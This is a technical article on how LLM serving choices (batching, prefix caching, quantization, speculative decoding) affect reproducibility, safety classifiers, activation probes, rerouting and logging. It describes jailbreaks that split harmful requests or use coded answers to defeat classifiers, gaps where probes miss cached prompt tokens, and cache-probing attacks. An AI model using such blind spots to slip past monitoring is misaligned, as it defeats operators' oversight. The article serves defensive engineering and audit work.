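An episode counts as changed if a single token differs, so many changes may be harmless. But an agent makes many requests in an episode, so small differences have more chances to arise and spread. If each of ten requests had an independent 3.5% chance of changing, about 30% of episodes would change, close to the 37.4% measured at 16 bits. If a changed token alters a tool call, the agent sees a different result and may then take different steps.

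Compressed weights made near-ties only about 1.2 times as common. Their main effect was that caching shifted the gap between the two most likely tokens 4.9 times as much at 3 bits as at 16. When Patodiya converted the 4-bit weights to a 16-bit file and ran them through llama.cpp's 16-bit programs, the share of changed episodes fell from 81.9% to 33.4%. The extra variation therefore came mainly from how llama.cpp calculates with compressed weights. Other engines may behave differently.

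Patodiya then tested whether the cached answers were random. In each of the four formats, the server answered 100 mathematics questions twice with the cache in a known state and twice without reusing it. Each method repeated its own answers exactly in three separate sessions, but the two methods' answers differed on 2 to 60 of the 100 questions, depending on the format. The server's answers were therefore predictable from the request and the cache contents together, but not from the request alone, which does not record what the cache holds.

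Earlier traffic determines what a cache contains, and the operator may have overlooked one of the caches. By default, llama.cpp keeps a second store of whole conversation states. When Patodiya repeated the cached run, 31 of 80 episodes changed with that store on, and only one changed with it off. llama.cpp's command for erasing its cache also reported success but left the cached data in place.

These experiments used models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on one type of consumer GPU, with no other users. Patodiya did not test a shared service but expects it to depend more on its history, because other people's requests also change the cache.

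### Modes that make answers repeatable

Thinking Machines Lab removed the effect of batch size by rewriting the three kinds of operation that add up lists of numbers so that they add in the same order whatever the batch size. With these changes, all 1,000 answers to the Feynman question were identical. In a separate speed test, vLLM took 42 seconds with the changes, instead of 26 without them, to produce 1,000 short answers.

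SGLang and vLLM each have a mode built on this method, which is off by default. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* lists several attention programs that work with its mode. One of them, FlashInfer, does not support prefix caching in this mode, and SGLang may select it automatically on NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs. Operators who want both deterministic inference and prefix caching on those GPUs may have to choose another program themselves.

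vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes that engine's mode as a beta feature. It runs on many NVIDIA, AMD and Intel processors, and developers have checked it on models that include DeepSeek-V3.1 and gpt-oss-120b. The example in vLLM's guide for Ascend chips turns prefix caching off.

The slowdown depends heavily on the test. When SGLang's deterministic mode launched in 2025, LMSYS measured an average slowdown of 34% on an 8-billion-parameter model, using one GPU with the prefix cache off. Xin and colleagues tested larger models on four GPUs with prefix caching on and found much larger slowdowns. They also built a faster alternative, Detent. An engine normally chooses among several GPU programs based on the batch, and many of those programs already add numbers in a consistent order. Detent keeps the fast programs and fixes the choices before the server starts.

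Another approach is to keep the batch the same shape. *CoRun* (2026) does this with padding, so GPU programs can keep their usual optimizations without other requests affecting the answer. *BlockLock* (2026) also fixes the batch's shape and is designed for replaying a chosen request in an audit.

| Method | Test | Cost compared with standard settings |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab's version of vLLM | 8-billion-parameter model, one GPU | 62% more time |
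| SGLang's mode, 2025 | 8-billion-parameter model, one GPU, no prefix cache | 34% more time on average |
| SGLang's mode, 2026 | 30- and 70-billion-parameter models, four GPUs | 1.59 to 6.34 times the time per output token |
| vLLM's mode, 2026 | Same models, four GPUs | 2.83 to 10.3 times the time per output token |
| Detent | Same models, four GPUs | 1.04 to 1.17 times the time per output token |
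| *BlockLock* | 8- and 14-billion-parameter models, groups of four requests | 5.4% to 6.9% more time |

Operators can't easily limit the slowdown to the few requests that might need an audit. In a test reported in *LLM-42* (2026), adding one request that needed a repeatable answer forced the whole batch onto slower programs and cut throughput by 56%. The paper suggests that such slowdowns may explain why operators mostly use these modes for debugging and verification. Detent's results are more encouraging, but the operator has to tune it for each type of traffic and replay requests with the same values.

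### Replaying an incident

If a user reports a harmful answer and an investigator resends the prompt, the server may be in a different state and return a harmless answer. The mismatch therefore doesn't show that the user invented the answer or that the log is wrong. Turning on a deterministic mode for the replay produces the same answer every time, but it may not be the one the user received.

Repeated attempts may also fail. If a particular wording appears in 0.8% of runs, as "New York City" did in the Feynman test, the probability of never seeing it in 100 independent attempts is

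$$(1-0.008)^{100}\approx0.45$$

The investigator would need about 373 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. This assumes that conditions vary during the replay as they did on the live service. A saved copy of the original answer is therefore better evidence of what the user saw than any number of replays.

Incidents involving agents are harder to replay, because an early difference can change everything that follows. An investigator can reduce this problem by testing each step with the recorded conversation up to that point, instead of rerunning the whole incident. Rounding may still change the answer at an individual step.

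On a private server, the operator can also control the cache. In Patodiya's test, switching off llama.cpp's second store made a repeated sequence of requests almost fully reproducible and raised the average request time from 0.290 to 0.305 seconds. Turning off all reuse raised it to 0.871 seconds. With only the second store off, the outcome still depended on the order of the episodes. Patodiya removed that dependence by overwriting the cache with a fixed prompt before each episode.

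A shared service can't reproduce a served answer for an audit without discarding other users' cached work. Separate caches for each tenant might help, because an auditor would then need to restore only one tenant's history. But other tenants' traffic would still affect batch sizes and when the server discards cache entries.

The same problem affects outside audits. An auditor who reruns requests to check that a provider used the promised model can't treat every mismatch as evidence that the provider swapped in another one. Xin and colleagues cite this kind of verification as one reason to make servers batch-invariant.

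### Do these differences change safety scores?

Before releasing a model, companies often test its safety on a system unlike the one users reach. For example, a test that sends each prompt once to an idle server uses small batches and few cached tokens. By contrast, *TraceLab* (2026) found that about 96% of prompt tokens in coding sessions with Claude and Codex came from the prefix cache. The published evidence suggests that batching and speculative decoding have little effect on average safety scores, although they can change individual answers.

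Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, compared answers to the same prompts under different batch conditions. In the first experiment, on three small models, automated scoring found that 0.51% of safety results changed, compared with 0.14% of results on general ability. Kadadekar then read 63 answers whose scores had changed and found a real change in behaviour in only 17. This implies a rate of about 0.16%, which weakens the initial evidence that safety was more fragile. The corrected rate is uncertain because only one person made these judgements.

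A larger experiment with 15 models found that safety results did not generally change more often than other results. The rate of safety changes ranged from zero to 2.39% across models. Changes from compliance to refusal outnumbered the reverse, 159 to 81. Models whose wording varied most under batching also had the most safety changes, so an operator could use unstable wording as a warning sign.

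Kadadekar also tested whether the content of other requests in the batch mattered and found no overall effect. The test could have missed an effect smaller than 4.7 percentage points, and Kadadekar could confirm that the requests had shared a batch in only 22.1% of cases. Of the 31 changes with a clear direction, 28 were towards unsafe answers, the opposite of the pattern across the 15 models. So few cases don't establish a general risk, but they are a reason to repeat the test with better checks that the requests share a batch.

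The best evidence that rounding caused the changes comes from 55 answers whose scores had changed in the first experiment. When Kadadekar ran them again, 22 changed on standard vLLM and none changed with vLLM's batch-invariant mode on.

Speculative decoding gave another null result. *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 2,859 answers produced with and without it. The text differed in 9.34% of cases, but only ten answers (0.35%) scored differently on safety, and refusal rates did not change detectably. Kadadekar also trained a drafter to prefer harmful answers. On its own, it refused only 2% of harmful requests, compared with 93% for the ordinary drafter. With the same main model, the two drafters led to identical output in all 4,006 cases, as the acceptance rule should ensure at temperature zero.

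These results don't cover higher temperatures or drafting methods such as EAGLE. For any one pair of models, the test could have missed a change of about seven or eight percentage points.

Patodiya measured the effect of caching on accuracy instead of refusals. In 1,300 comparisons on mathematics questions, caching made 13 wrong answers correct and seven correct answers wrong. Accuracy rose by an average of 0.46 percentage points (95% interval −0.15 to 1.15). The frequent changes in wording therefore do not show that caching makes models less accurate. Patodiya cites an earlier study that found a consistent shift in accuracy and a more recent one that did not. The agents completed too few tasks for a useful comparison of their success rates.

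Automated scoring exaggerated the effect of batching in Kadadekar's study and of caching in Patodiya's. Patodiya's first scoring program rejected correct answers that were in an unexpected format, which inflated the number of changes about fourfold. Evaluators should therefore read the affected answers before concluding that a serving optimization has changed a model's safety.

An average score can stay the same while individual results change. At Kadadekar's corrected rate of 0.16%, a different batch setting would change about 1,600 results in a million. A company therefore can't assume that the live service will refuse a borderline prompt that the model refused in testing. Kadadekar recommends testing refusals with the same model, batch setting and GPU programs that users will get, alongside ordinary questions as a control. Kadadekar also advises checking the compressed model first, because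 related experiments on the same software found much larger effects from compressing the weights than from batching.

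## Where in the stack should safety checks run?

Providers train their models to refuse harmful requests and also run separate classifiers that look for harmful requests and answers. No single position in the serving stack gives a classifier everything it needs. A check at the entry gateway covers every request but no answers. A check inside the model worker, the process that runs the model on a GPU, adds very little computation but can miss anything the engine skips because of caching. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both found that a check that uses little compute on all traffic, backed by a more compute-intensive check on a small share of it, works better than either alone.

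### Five positions

| Position | What a check can read there | What it misses | Delay it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry gateway | The request and the tenant's identity | The answer | The check's running time, unless prefill runs alongside it |
| Before the cache lookup | The full prompt, cached or not | The answer | The same, and longer for long prompts |
| Model worker | Activations of the tokens being processed | Cached tokens and answers from a semantic cache | Very little per token |
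| Output stream | The answer so far, and the prompt if supplied | Text still to come | The time to fill and check each chunk |
| After completion | The whole exchange and patterns across requests | Any chance to block the answer | None |

A gateway check is easy to install because it needs no access to the model, but operators should review its defaults. Kong's *AI AWS Guardrails Policy* describes an add-on for Kong's gateway that sends text to Amazon's content checker. By default, the add-on checks only the input, so operators have to change a setting to check answers too.

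If a check reads the whole prompt before the cache lookup, a cache hit can't bypass it. The drawback is repeated reading. Suppose that an agent makes 50 requests and each adds 400 tokens to the conversation. The classifier then has to read

$$400\times(1+2+\dots+50)=510{,}000\ \text{tokens}$$

although only 20,000 of them are new. A classifier that is itself a language model can avoid most of this work with its own prefix cache. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, say that prompt caching is what makes their repeated checks affordable at Anthropic. This second cache also holds data computed from customers' text, so it needs the same separation between tenants as the main model's cache.

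Checks that run after a response is complete can find attacks split across many requests. Anthropic keeps all traffic to its most capable models for 30 days, partly for this purpose.

### Reading questions and answers together

Anthropic's first version of this defence used one classifier for requests and another for answers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that it added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

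Testers later found two kinds of jailbreak (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) that worked against this design. One split a harmful request into pieces and scattered them through harmless material. The other made the model answer in coded language, which looked harmless when a classifier checked the answer without the question.

Cunningham and colleagues therefore built an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request while the model is still writing. It took 50% more compute to run, so they added a smaller classifier that screens all traffic and passes only about 10% to the exchange classifier.

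The production version replaces the smaller classifier with an activation probe, which is a small classifier that reads the numbers passed between the model's layers (activations). The model computes these numbers anyway, so the probe adds almost no work. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier. If the probe's score is high, the system also runs a specially trained version of Claude Haiku 4.5 and combines the two scores.

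| System | Relative computing cost | Serious jailbreaks per 100,000 attempts | Refusals on live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100% | 1.87 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.89 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.88 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 0.51 | 0.050% |

The fall in compute overhead is the best-supported result. If the first row corresponds to the 23.7% overhead of 2025, the newest system adds less than 1% to the compute needed for serving. Its refusal rate comes from a December 2025 test that scored live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe passed about 5.5% of that traffic to the second stage.

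The evidence on jailbreaks is weaker because the counts are small. Testers found 13 serious jailbreaks against the first system, two against the second, five against the third and one against the last. At the first system's rate, they would have found about four in the 226,000 attempts against the exchange classifier, so the difference could be due to chance. The systems also protected different models. Attack times give some further support. A jailbreak that worked on every test question took an average of 27 hours to find against the first system, and the only one found against the exchange classifier took 100 hours.

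### Probes for cyberattacks

Google DeepMind has put probes into Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) compared probes that read only the user's input with language models that read the same text. The table compares their preferred probe, which reads the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash, with Flash itself acting as a classifier.

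| Error | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged ordinary short prompts | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Flagged ordinary long prompts | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Flagged harmless security questions | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Missed short attacks | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Missed attacks in long prompts | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Missed attacks spread over several turns | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Missed known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Missed newly written jailbreaks | 42.5% | 20.7% |

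The probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. A combination that sent only uncertain cases to Flash made fewer errors than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. The error measure gives the most weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic. But the margins of error overlap, and Kramár and colleagues do not claim to have solved the problem of attackers who adapt to the defence.

Simpler probes failed on long prompts. One that averaged its scores over the whole prompt missed 99% of the attacks in long prompts, because a short harmful request barely changes the average over so much text. The preferred probe uses the highest-scoring stretch of ten tokens instead.

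Reflection AI, another model developer, built the Iris Cyber Probe (ICP) for whole agent sessions, including the model's reasoning and tool calls (Alfano, Stein et al., 2026, *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*). With a threshold chosen to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions, it flagged 94.1% of harmful test sessions and 5.4% of harmless ones. On 3,217 harmless coding sessions from real users, it flagged 0.56%.

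Kimi K3, a language model that read the text, did almost as well as ICP at flagging harmful sessions (92.6%). ICP was much better at finding the harmful passages within a session, flagging 93.1% of them compared with Kimi K3's 72.7%. ICP also flagged 21% of the passages labelled harmless in harmful sessions, though many of those labels looked wrong on inspection.

Alfano and colleagues also measured what the probe does to a working server. They ran Reflection's model Beam in SGLang on four GPUs with 64 simultaneous users, who received each token only after its score arrived. With the probe on one of the same GPUs, output fell by 4.8% and the median time to first token rose from 288 to 385 ms. With the probe on a fifth GPU, output fell by only 0.6%. Output per GPU, however, was then about a fifth lower than without monitoring:

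$$\frac{0.994\times4}{5}\approx0.80$$

Whether a monitor shares hardware with the model it watches also affects security. Research from November 2026 found that a monitor on the same server may not be isolated from the model. ICP's tests covered users who misuse a model, and Alfano and colleagues leave open how well the probe would detect a model that tries to evade it.

### What a probe misses when the prefix is cached

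In the coding sessions that *TraceLab* examined, about 96% of prompt tokens came from the prefix cache. The engine does not process those tokens again, so it produces no new activations for them. According to vLLM's documentation, its cache holds keys and values, while probes read activations. A probe that reads only the current run would therefore cover about 4% of such a prompt. This follows from the design of the cache, not from a published test of how much harm a probe would miss.

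The new tokens carry some information about the cached text, because the model uses the cached keys and values to process them, but that may not be enough to raise an alarm. Alfano and colleagues trained ICP to give a harmful request a high score and a harmless reply a low one. If the request is in the cache and only the harmless reply is new, the probe should produce a low score.

vLLM already has to deal with a similar problem. Some requests ask for prompt log-probabilities, which show how likely the model found each token of the prompt. The engine gets these numbers from the computation that a cache hit skips. According to a hosted copy of vLLM's documentation, the engine automatically stops such requests from reading the prefix cache, though they still write to it.

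*Fix prompt_logprobs non-determinism with prefix caching* (factnn, 2026), a proposed correction to vLLM, suggests that this protection may not always have worked. It reports that the prompt_logprobs values changed with the order of requests because the engine never filled in the positions covered by a cache hit. This seems to conflict with the documented behaviour, and it may apply to particular versions or settings. Such a gap can go unnoticed because the user would receive numbers instead of an error.

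An operator could make monitored requests bypass the cache in the same way. The probe would then read the whole prompt, but the server would have to recompute the cached tokens. At Cloudflare's peak hit rate of 80%, bypassing the cache for every request would increase prefill work fivefold.

Saving the probe's results along with the cache would cost much less. A stateless probe scores each token from that token's activations alone, so the engine needs to keep only the earlier scores, or the highest of them. A stateful probe also carries a summary of the conversation from one token to the next. If $h_i$ stands for the activations at token $i$ and $m_i$ for the probe's summary, then

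$$m_i=g(m_{i-1},h_i)$$

where $g$ is the probe's fixed update rule. Since $h_i$ depends only on tokens 1 to $i$, so does $m_i$. The engine can therefore save the summary at the end of each cached block and reload it with the block, for the same reason that it can reuse keys and values.

ICP's summary is only 128 numbers, or 256 bytes at two bytes per number. By comparison, one 16-token block of OPT-13B's KV cache takes about 13 megabytes. Anthropic's production probe keeps only one number, a moving average of its scores. If the engine did not save the summary, ICP would have to start from zero in the middle of a conversation.

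Saving the activations themselves would let the operator apply a new probe to old text. The storage required depends on how many layers the probe reads. OPT-13B's KV cache holds 80 vectors per token, a key and a value for each of its 40 layers. Saving one layer's activations would add one vector per token, or 1.25%. Saving all 40 layers' activations, as a probe like Anthropic's requires, would add 50%. Newer models often store much smaller keys and values, so the relative increase would be greater.

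A saved score is valid only for the probe and policy that produced it, so the operator has to record both, much as Song and colleagues proposed recording the adapter and weights behind each cache entry. When prefill and decode run on separate machines, the operator also has to transfer the saved scores and summary with the KV cache.

### Rechecking stored answers

A hit in a semantic cache skips the model, so a probe has nothing to read. An output check between the cache and the user still covers cached answers as well as new ones. If the cache sits between the output check and the user, an answer may go through that check only once, when the model first writes it.

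That single check can become outdated. The operator may have tightened its policy since then, or the new user may lack permissions that the first user had. The cache also pairs the old answer with a new question, and the classifier has only checked that answer against the first question. This matters because an answer can look harmless without its question, as did the coded answers that defeated Anthropic's first classifiers.

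Rechecking a stored answer together with the new prompt requires running a classifier but not generating a new answer, so it should keep most of the cache's savings. An operator could also label each stored answer with the policy version that approved it and delete it when the policy changes. Even with both measures, tenants still need separate indexes, because an answer that looks harmless can contain someone else's private information or come from cache poisoning.

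### Checking before release or alongside it

For streamed answers, operators must either hold text back until a check finishes (synchronous mode) or send it while the check runs (asynchronous mode). AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes both options for Guardrails, the content checker in Amazon Bedrock. The default is synchronous mode, which holds back one or more chunks until the check finishes. AWS says this adds some delay but is more accurate than asynchronous mode.

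Azure OpenAI also holds text back by default. Its asynchronous filter adds no delay, but Microsoft warns that the filter's signal can lag because it arrives in steps of up to about 1,000 characters, or roughly 170 English words, which a user may already have read. When Microsoft introduced the filter in 2023, it limited it to approved customers because harmful text might get through before the signal. All customers can now turn it on.

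The delay from holding text back depends mainly on the size of the chunks. If a chunk has $n$ tokens, the model takes time $t$ per token and the check takes time $c$, the first text reaches the user later by

$$(n-1)\,t+c$$

Kong gives a 50-token buffer as an example. At 30 ms per token and an assumed 100 ms per check, this adds a delay of about 1.6 seconds. The delay need not grow with later chunks if each check finishes before the next chunk is full. AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026) sets a default of 50 characters, or about 12 tokens, for Bedrock's agents. That would cut the delay to about 0.4 seconds but require about four times as many checks. Each check would also cover less text, unless it can include earlier chunks.

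Even a check before release can't take back chunks it has already approved. In 795 of the 2,828 harmful sessions in ICP's test (28%), the first flag came only after the first harmful passage. Anthropic's classifiers can also stop an answer partway through, and Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* tells developers to discard the partial text. An app can remove text from a screen, but it can't undo an email an agent has sent, so checking before release matters more for tool calls than for prose.

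Operators also have to notice when a check stops an answer. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* points out that these refusals arrive with a normal success code, so a monitor that counts only errors will miss them.

### Reading accepted tokens, not drafts

With speculative decoding, a safety check should read only the tokens that the main model has accepted, because users never receive the others. If each draft token has a 50% chance of acceptance and the drafter proposes four at a time, the server accepts an average of 0.94 draft tokens per step and discards 3.06. A check that read every draft token would mostly process discarded text, and could stop a harmless answer because of words the main model rejected. For example, Kadadekar's harmful drafter would probably have triggered such a check, even though the drafter did not change the answers at temperature zero.

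In speculative decoding, the main model computes activations for all the drafted tokens in one pass, including those it then rejects. If an activation probe keeps a running summary of the tokens, the engine has to wait for the acceptance decision before updating that summary, or restore it to its state at the last accepted token. Otherwise the rejected tokens would affect the scores for the rest of the answer.

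Probing a token's activations also involves a short, unavoidable wait, with or without speculative decoding, because the model computes those activations only in the pass after the one that generates the token. A server that holds each token until a probe has scored it must therefore run one more pass before releasing it, while a text classifier can start as soon as the token is generated.

### Rerouting as a safeguard

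A provider can also send a suspicious request to a weaker model. Anthropic did this when it launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. If Fable's classifiers detected a request about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or copying the model's abilities, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Opus 4.8 lacked the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests.

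Rerouting makes false alarms less harmful, because the user still gets an answer. This allowed Anthropic to set the classifiers cautiously and to reroute most biology and chemistry requests. Anthropic said at launch that fewer than 5% of sessions involved any rerouting and that it told users each time. Telling users is fairer, but the change of model also leaves the kind of revealing record that Chen warned about. Anthropic's current interface can also return the category, such as "cyber".

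If a classifier stops Fable partway through a streamed answer, the fallback model continues from the text already sent. Without streaming, the fallback model starts a new answer, and the user never receives the partial one.

Anthropic stores the decision to reroute a request for about an hour, within the customer's organization, as a hash of the conversation so far and the name of the model that answered. Later requests in that conversation normally go straight to the fallback model, even if they are harmless. The short lifetime limits how long an outdated decision can persist, and a similar limit would be sensible for stored answers too.

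### Do all routes carry the same checks?

Safety checks differ between routes partly by design. Anthropic sets safeguards separately for each model and type of harm, according to what the model can do. Claude Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5, but Anthropic lifted some of its safeguards for approved users. A router therefore has to select checks based on which product the customer is using and what the customer may do with it, as well as the model's weights.

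Automatic rerouting is not available everywhere. Anthropic offers it on its own service and on one version of its Google Cloud service, but not for batch jobs. The setting also does not carry over to model calls an agent makes from inside a tool. *Fallbacks*, a guide to the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, warns that Bedrock, Vertex and Azure ignore the setting. On Bedrock, AWS returns Fable's refusal and leaves the customer to try another model.

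These gaps leave the user without an answer but do not remove the safety check. The same is true if the fallback model is overloaded, because Anthropic then returns the original refusal. With the setting that Red Hat describes, however, requests skip any check in the routing process when that process fails.

Some routes have no check. Microsoft's *Content filtering in Azure AI Studio* notes that the platform's content filter does not cover Whisper, a speech recognition model. The filter can still examine a transcript if the app passes it to a filtered chat model, but the developer has to add a check if the app only stores or displays it.

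Operators can look for such gaps with the method Song and colleagues used for cache keys. They can send the same test prompt by each route, including batch jobs, fallbacks and cache hits, and see whether the expected check runs every time.

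## What should be logged, and at which layer?

To find out why an answer contained someone else's text, or whether a safety check ran, an operator has to combine records from several layers of the serving stack. The entry gateway has the tenant's identity, the router has the chosen model and machine, and the engine has the cache hits, the batch and the software version. The operator can join these records reliably only if every layer logs the same request identifier. These logs can also leak private data, so operators have to decide what to leave out, how long to keep the rest and who may read it.

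### One identifier for every layer

Any one layer's log leaves gaps. Chen found that CloudTrail, Amazon's log of account activity, records the caller and the requested model for ordinary Bedrock calls by default, but not token counts. It therefore can't show how much of the prompt came from a cache. An engine's log may show that a request reused 5,600 cached tokens, but not whose request it was, because requests normally reach the engine without the tenant's identity.

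vLLM also gives each request an identifier of its own. If the gateway uses a different one, an investigator has to match the two logs by time. On a service that receives 1,000 requests per second, a window of 50 ms contains about 50 candidates. The gateway should therefore create one identifier and pass it to every later component. It should also return the identifier with the answer, so that a customer can quote it in a complaint.

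One request can lead to several model runs. The router may retry it on another machine, or a safety check may send it to a fallback model. Each run needs its own number under the request's shared identifier, because otherwise an investigator could mistake the record of a failed attempt for that of the answer. When an outside routing service forwards the request, it also has to pass the identifier to the model provider, which may see only the routing service's account.

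### An example record

Suppose that an app sends a 6,000-token prompt and its user later complains about the answer. An invented record of that request might look like this:

| Field | Recorded by | Example | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request identifier | Gateway, then every layer | R-5519 | Which records belong together? |
| Arrival time | Gateway | 2 December, 14:03:07 UTC | What else was happening on the service? |
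| Tenant and key number | Gateway | Tenant 418, key 3 | Who sent the request, and whom should the operator notify? |
| Cache group | Gateway | 418-B | Who could share this request's cache entries? |
| Model requested and model used | Router | Large, large | Did a different model answer? |
| Machines | Router | Prefill 12, decode 31 | Which other requests used the same memory? |
| Reason for the route | Router | Normal | Did a failure or fallback change the path? |
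| Software, weights and settings | Engine | Build 208, weights 14, settings 77 | Did a recent change cause the fault? |
| Prompt tokens | Engine | 6,000 in total, 5,600 cached, 400 computed | Did the engine process the whole prompt? |
| Origin of cached tokens | Engine | Group 418-B | Did the engine reuse another tenant's entry? |
| Batch size | Engine | 28 to 35 requests | Does the fault appear only under certain loads? |
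| Safety check | The check itself | Policy 9, 6,000 tokens read, allowed | Did the check run, and how much did it cover? |
| Ending | Engine | 310 tokens, completed | Did something stop the answer early? |
| Answer fingerprint | Gateway | A keyed hash | Did the service send the text in the complaint? |

After a suspected leak, the machine and time fields identify the requests that could have left data in the same memory. The token counts also allow a simple test, because the cached and newly computed tokens should add up to the whole prompt:

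$$5{,}600+400=6{,}000$$

In the Cloudflare leak, the engine replaced each overlong prompt with a one-token placeholder. A check comparing the number of tokens processed with the length of the original prompt would probably have raised an alarm at the first affected answer, without anyone having to read a customer's text.

If the answer was harmful, the safety field shows which policy applied and how much text the check covered. If an activation probe read only the 400 new tokens, the record would show that the rest of the text wasn't checked. The routing reason shows whether the request took a path without the check.

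For a complaint about quality, the most useful fields are the model, the software and the batch size. The operator has to record them when it serves the request, because resending the prompt often fails to reproduce the answer. If the user and the operator disagree about what the answer said, the operator can hash the user's copy and compare it with the logged fingerprint to check whether the service sent exactly that text.

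### How faults at Anthropic went unnoticed

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, describes three overlapping faults that made Claude's answers worse in August and early September. The largest was a routing fault that began on 5 August and sent some short Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for prompts of up to a million tokens. At first it affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August then sent more requests to those servers, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.

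About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. A small share of requests can affect a large share of users because each user sends many. If every request had an independent 0.8% chance of going astray, a user who sent 45 would have about a 30% chance of seeing at least one bad route:

$$1-(1-0.008)^{45}\approx0.30$$

The real requests were not independent, because Anthropic's routing was "sticky". Follow-up requests tended to return to the same wrong server, so some users had a much worse experience than others. Misrouting also varied by platform, peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and staying below 0.0004% on Google Cloud.

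The other two faults began in late August. One was a wrong setting on some servers that occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The other was a compiler bug in a fast method for finding the most likely tokens, which made the method return completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and turning on debugging tools could change the outcome. Anthropic never reproduced this fault on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there as a precaution.

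Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic did not start investigating until late that month. Its evaluations had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, staff did not immediately connect them with that day's load-balancing change.

Privacy rules slowed the diagnosis further. Anthropic limits how and when its engineers can read conversations, especially those users have not submitted as feedback, so the engineers could not examine many of the bad answers they needed in order to identify or reproduce the faults.

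Metadata might have been enough to find the routing fault. Anthropic could later calculate what share of requests had been misrouted, so it evidently had some routing records. But it said it lacked a clear way to connect complaints with recent changes. If each complaint had carried a request identifier, engineers could have counted complaints by server type. Servers that handled 0.8% of requests but drew, say, 10% of complaints would have stood out.

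Finding the stray characters, however, requires some reading of the answers. A program can do this, and Anthropic has added an automated test for unexpected characters to its deployment process. It also decided to run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems and to build tools for investigating complaints without weakening users' privacy.

### Would cache attacks appear in the logs?

Attacks that recover another user's prompt should be visible in logs, because they send many requests with the same beginning and different endings. If each log entry records the tenant, a fingerprint of the prompt's beginning and the number of cached tokens, an attack like PROMPTPEEK would appear as one tenant trying thousands of continuations of the same beginning, most of which match no additional cached tokens.

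Some legitimate traffic resembles an attacker's. An agent's requests also share a long beginning, but each one normally extends the one before. A company that fills one template with thousands of customer records is harder to distinguish from an attacker, because its requests also share a beginning and then diverge.

Yan and Zhang's defence, Mirage, checks for this kind of pattern while the server is running. It succeeded almost every time in their tests, which suggests that it detected nearly every attack. But the tests measured how well delayed answers protect the victim. There seems to be no published measurement of how reliably an analyst could identify attackers from a commercial service's logs.

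False alarms would matter a great deal. Suppose that ten of a million accounts are probing the cache, and that a detector catches all ten but wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. The share of flagged accounts that are really probing is then

$$\frac{10}{10+0.001\times999{,}990}\approx1\%$$

An alarm could justify a closer look or a temporary limit on cache sharing, but it would be poor grounds for closing an account.

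Other attacks leave little or no evidence. Someone who already has a document can check for it with one request that looks like any other. Watching a victim's encrypted traffic leaves no trace in the provider's logs.

Logs give much firmer evidence about the cache itself, because the operator doesn't have to judge anyone's intentions. If a provider promises each group a separate cache, no request should hit another group's entries, and a single such hit proves that the separation has failed. This test still misses probing within a group, such as between users of an app that sends all its traffic through one account. Only the app's developer can connect those requests with individual users.

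### When the log leaks

In November 2026, an intruder broke into part of the systems of NEAR AI, which sells private access to AI models. According to NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026), the intruder used a flaw in SGLang to run code on one inference server and then reached other internal systems. NEAR AI revoked two customers' API keys that had been exposed in logs. Anyone who reads an API key can send requests in the customer's name until the company revokes it.

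The intruder also took the chat history, settings and logs of 18 agents on an older system, and account details for about 100 users. On 8 November, the intruder could have watched requests as the compromised server processed them, including those in the company's confidential mode. That mode uses hardware that protects data from the operator and the host machine, but the SGLang flaw was in software running inside the protected environment.

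Leaving logs out would have limited what the intruder could learn about past requests, but it would not have protected the requests then in progress. A log should therefore never contain a working key, and the example record above stores only the key's number. Operators can also let inference servers add log entries but not read old ones. An intruder who controls an engine could still falsify its new entries, which is another reason to keep the gateway's record on a separate system.

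### Keeping less

Content means prompts, answers and files. Metadata describes a request without including its text, for example the time, caller, model, token counts and cost. Some data falls between the two, such as a safety classifier's label, which can reveal the subject of a prompt even if the prompt was not stored. Even metadata such as the choice of model can hint at the topic.

Metadata often outlasts content. Chen found that the self-hosted version of Helicone, a tool for logging model requests, sets a three-month expiry on the text of requests and answers but not on the other fields. CloudTrail keeps 90 days of account events without any setup. These records can still be stolen, misused or subpoenaed after the text is gone, so switching off content logging removes only part of the risk.

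An operator can reduce the remaining risk by dividing access to the logs. Engineers who investigate slow servers need machine names and batch sizes but not customers' names, while billing staff need the reverse. If only the gateway's log holds the tenant's identity and the engine's log holds just the request identifier, the operator can require separate permission to join the two and record each time someone does. The operator could also require the customer's consent before anyone reads content, which a user might give by attaching an answer to a complaint.

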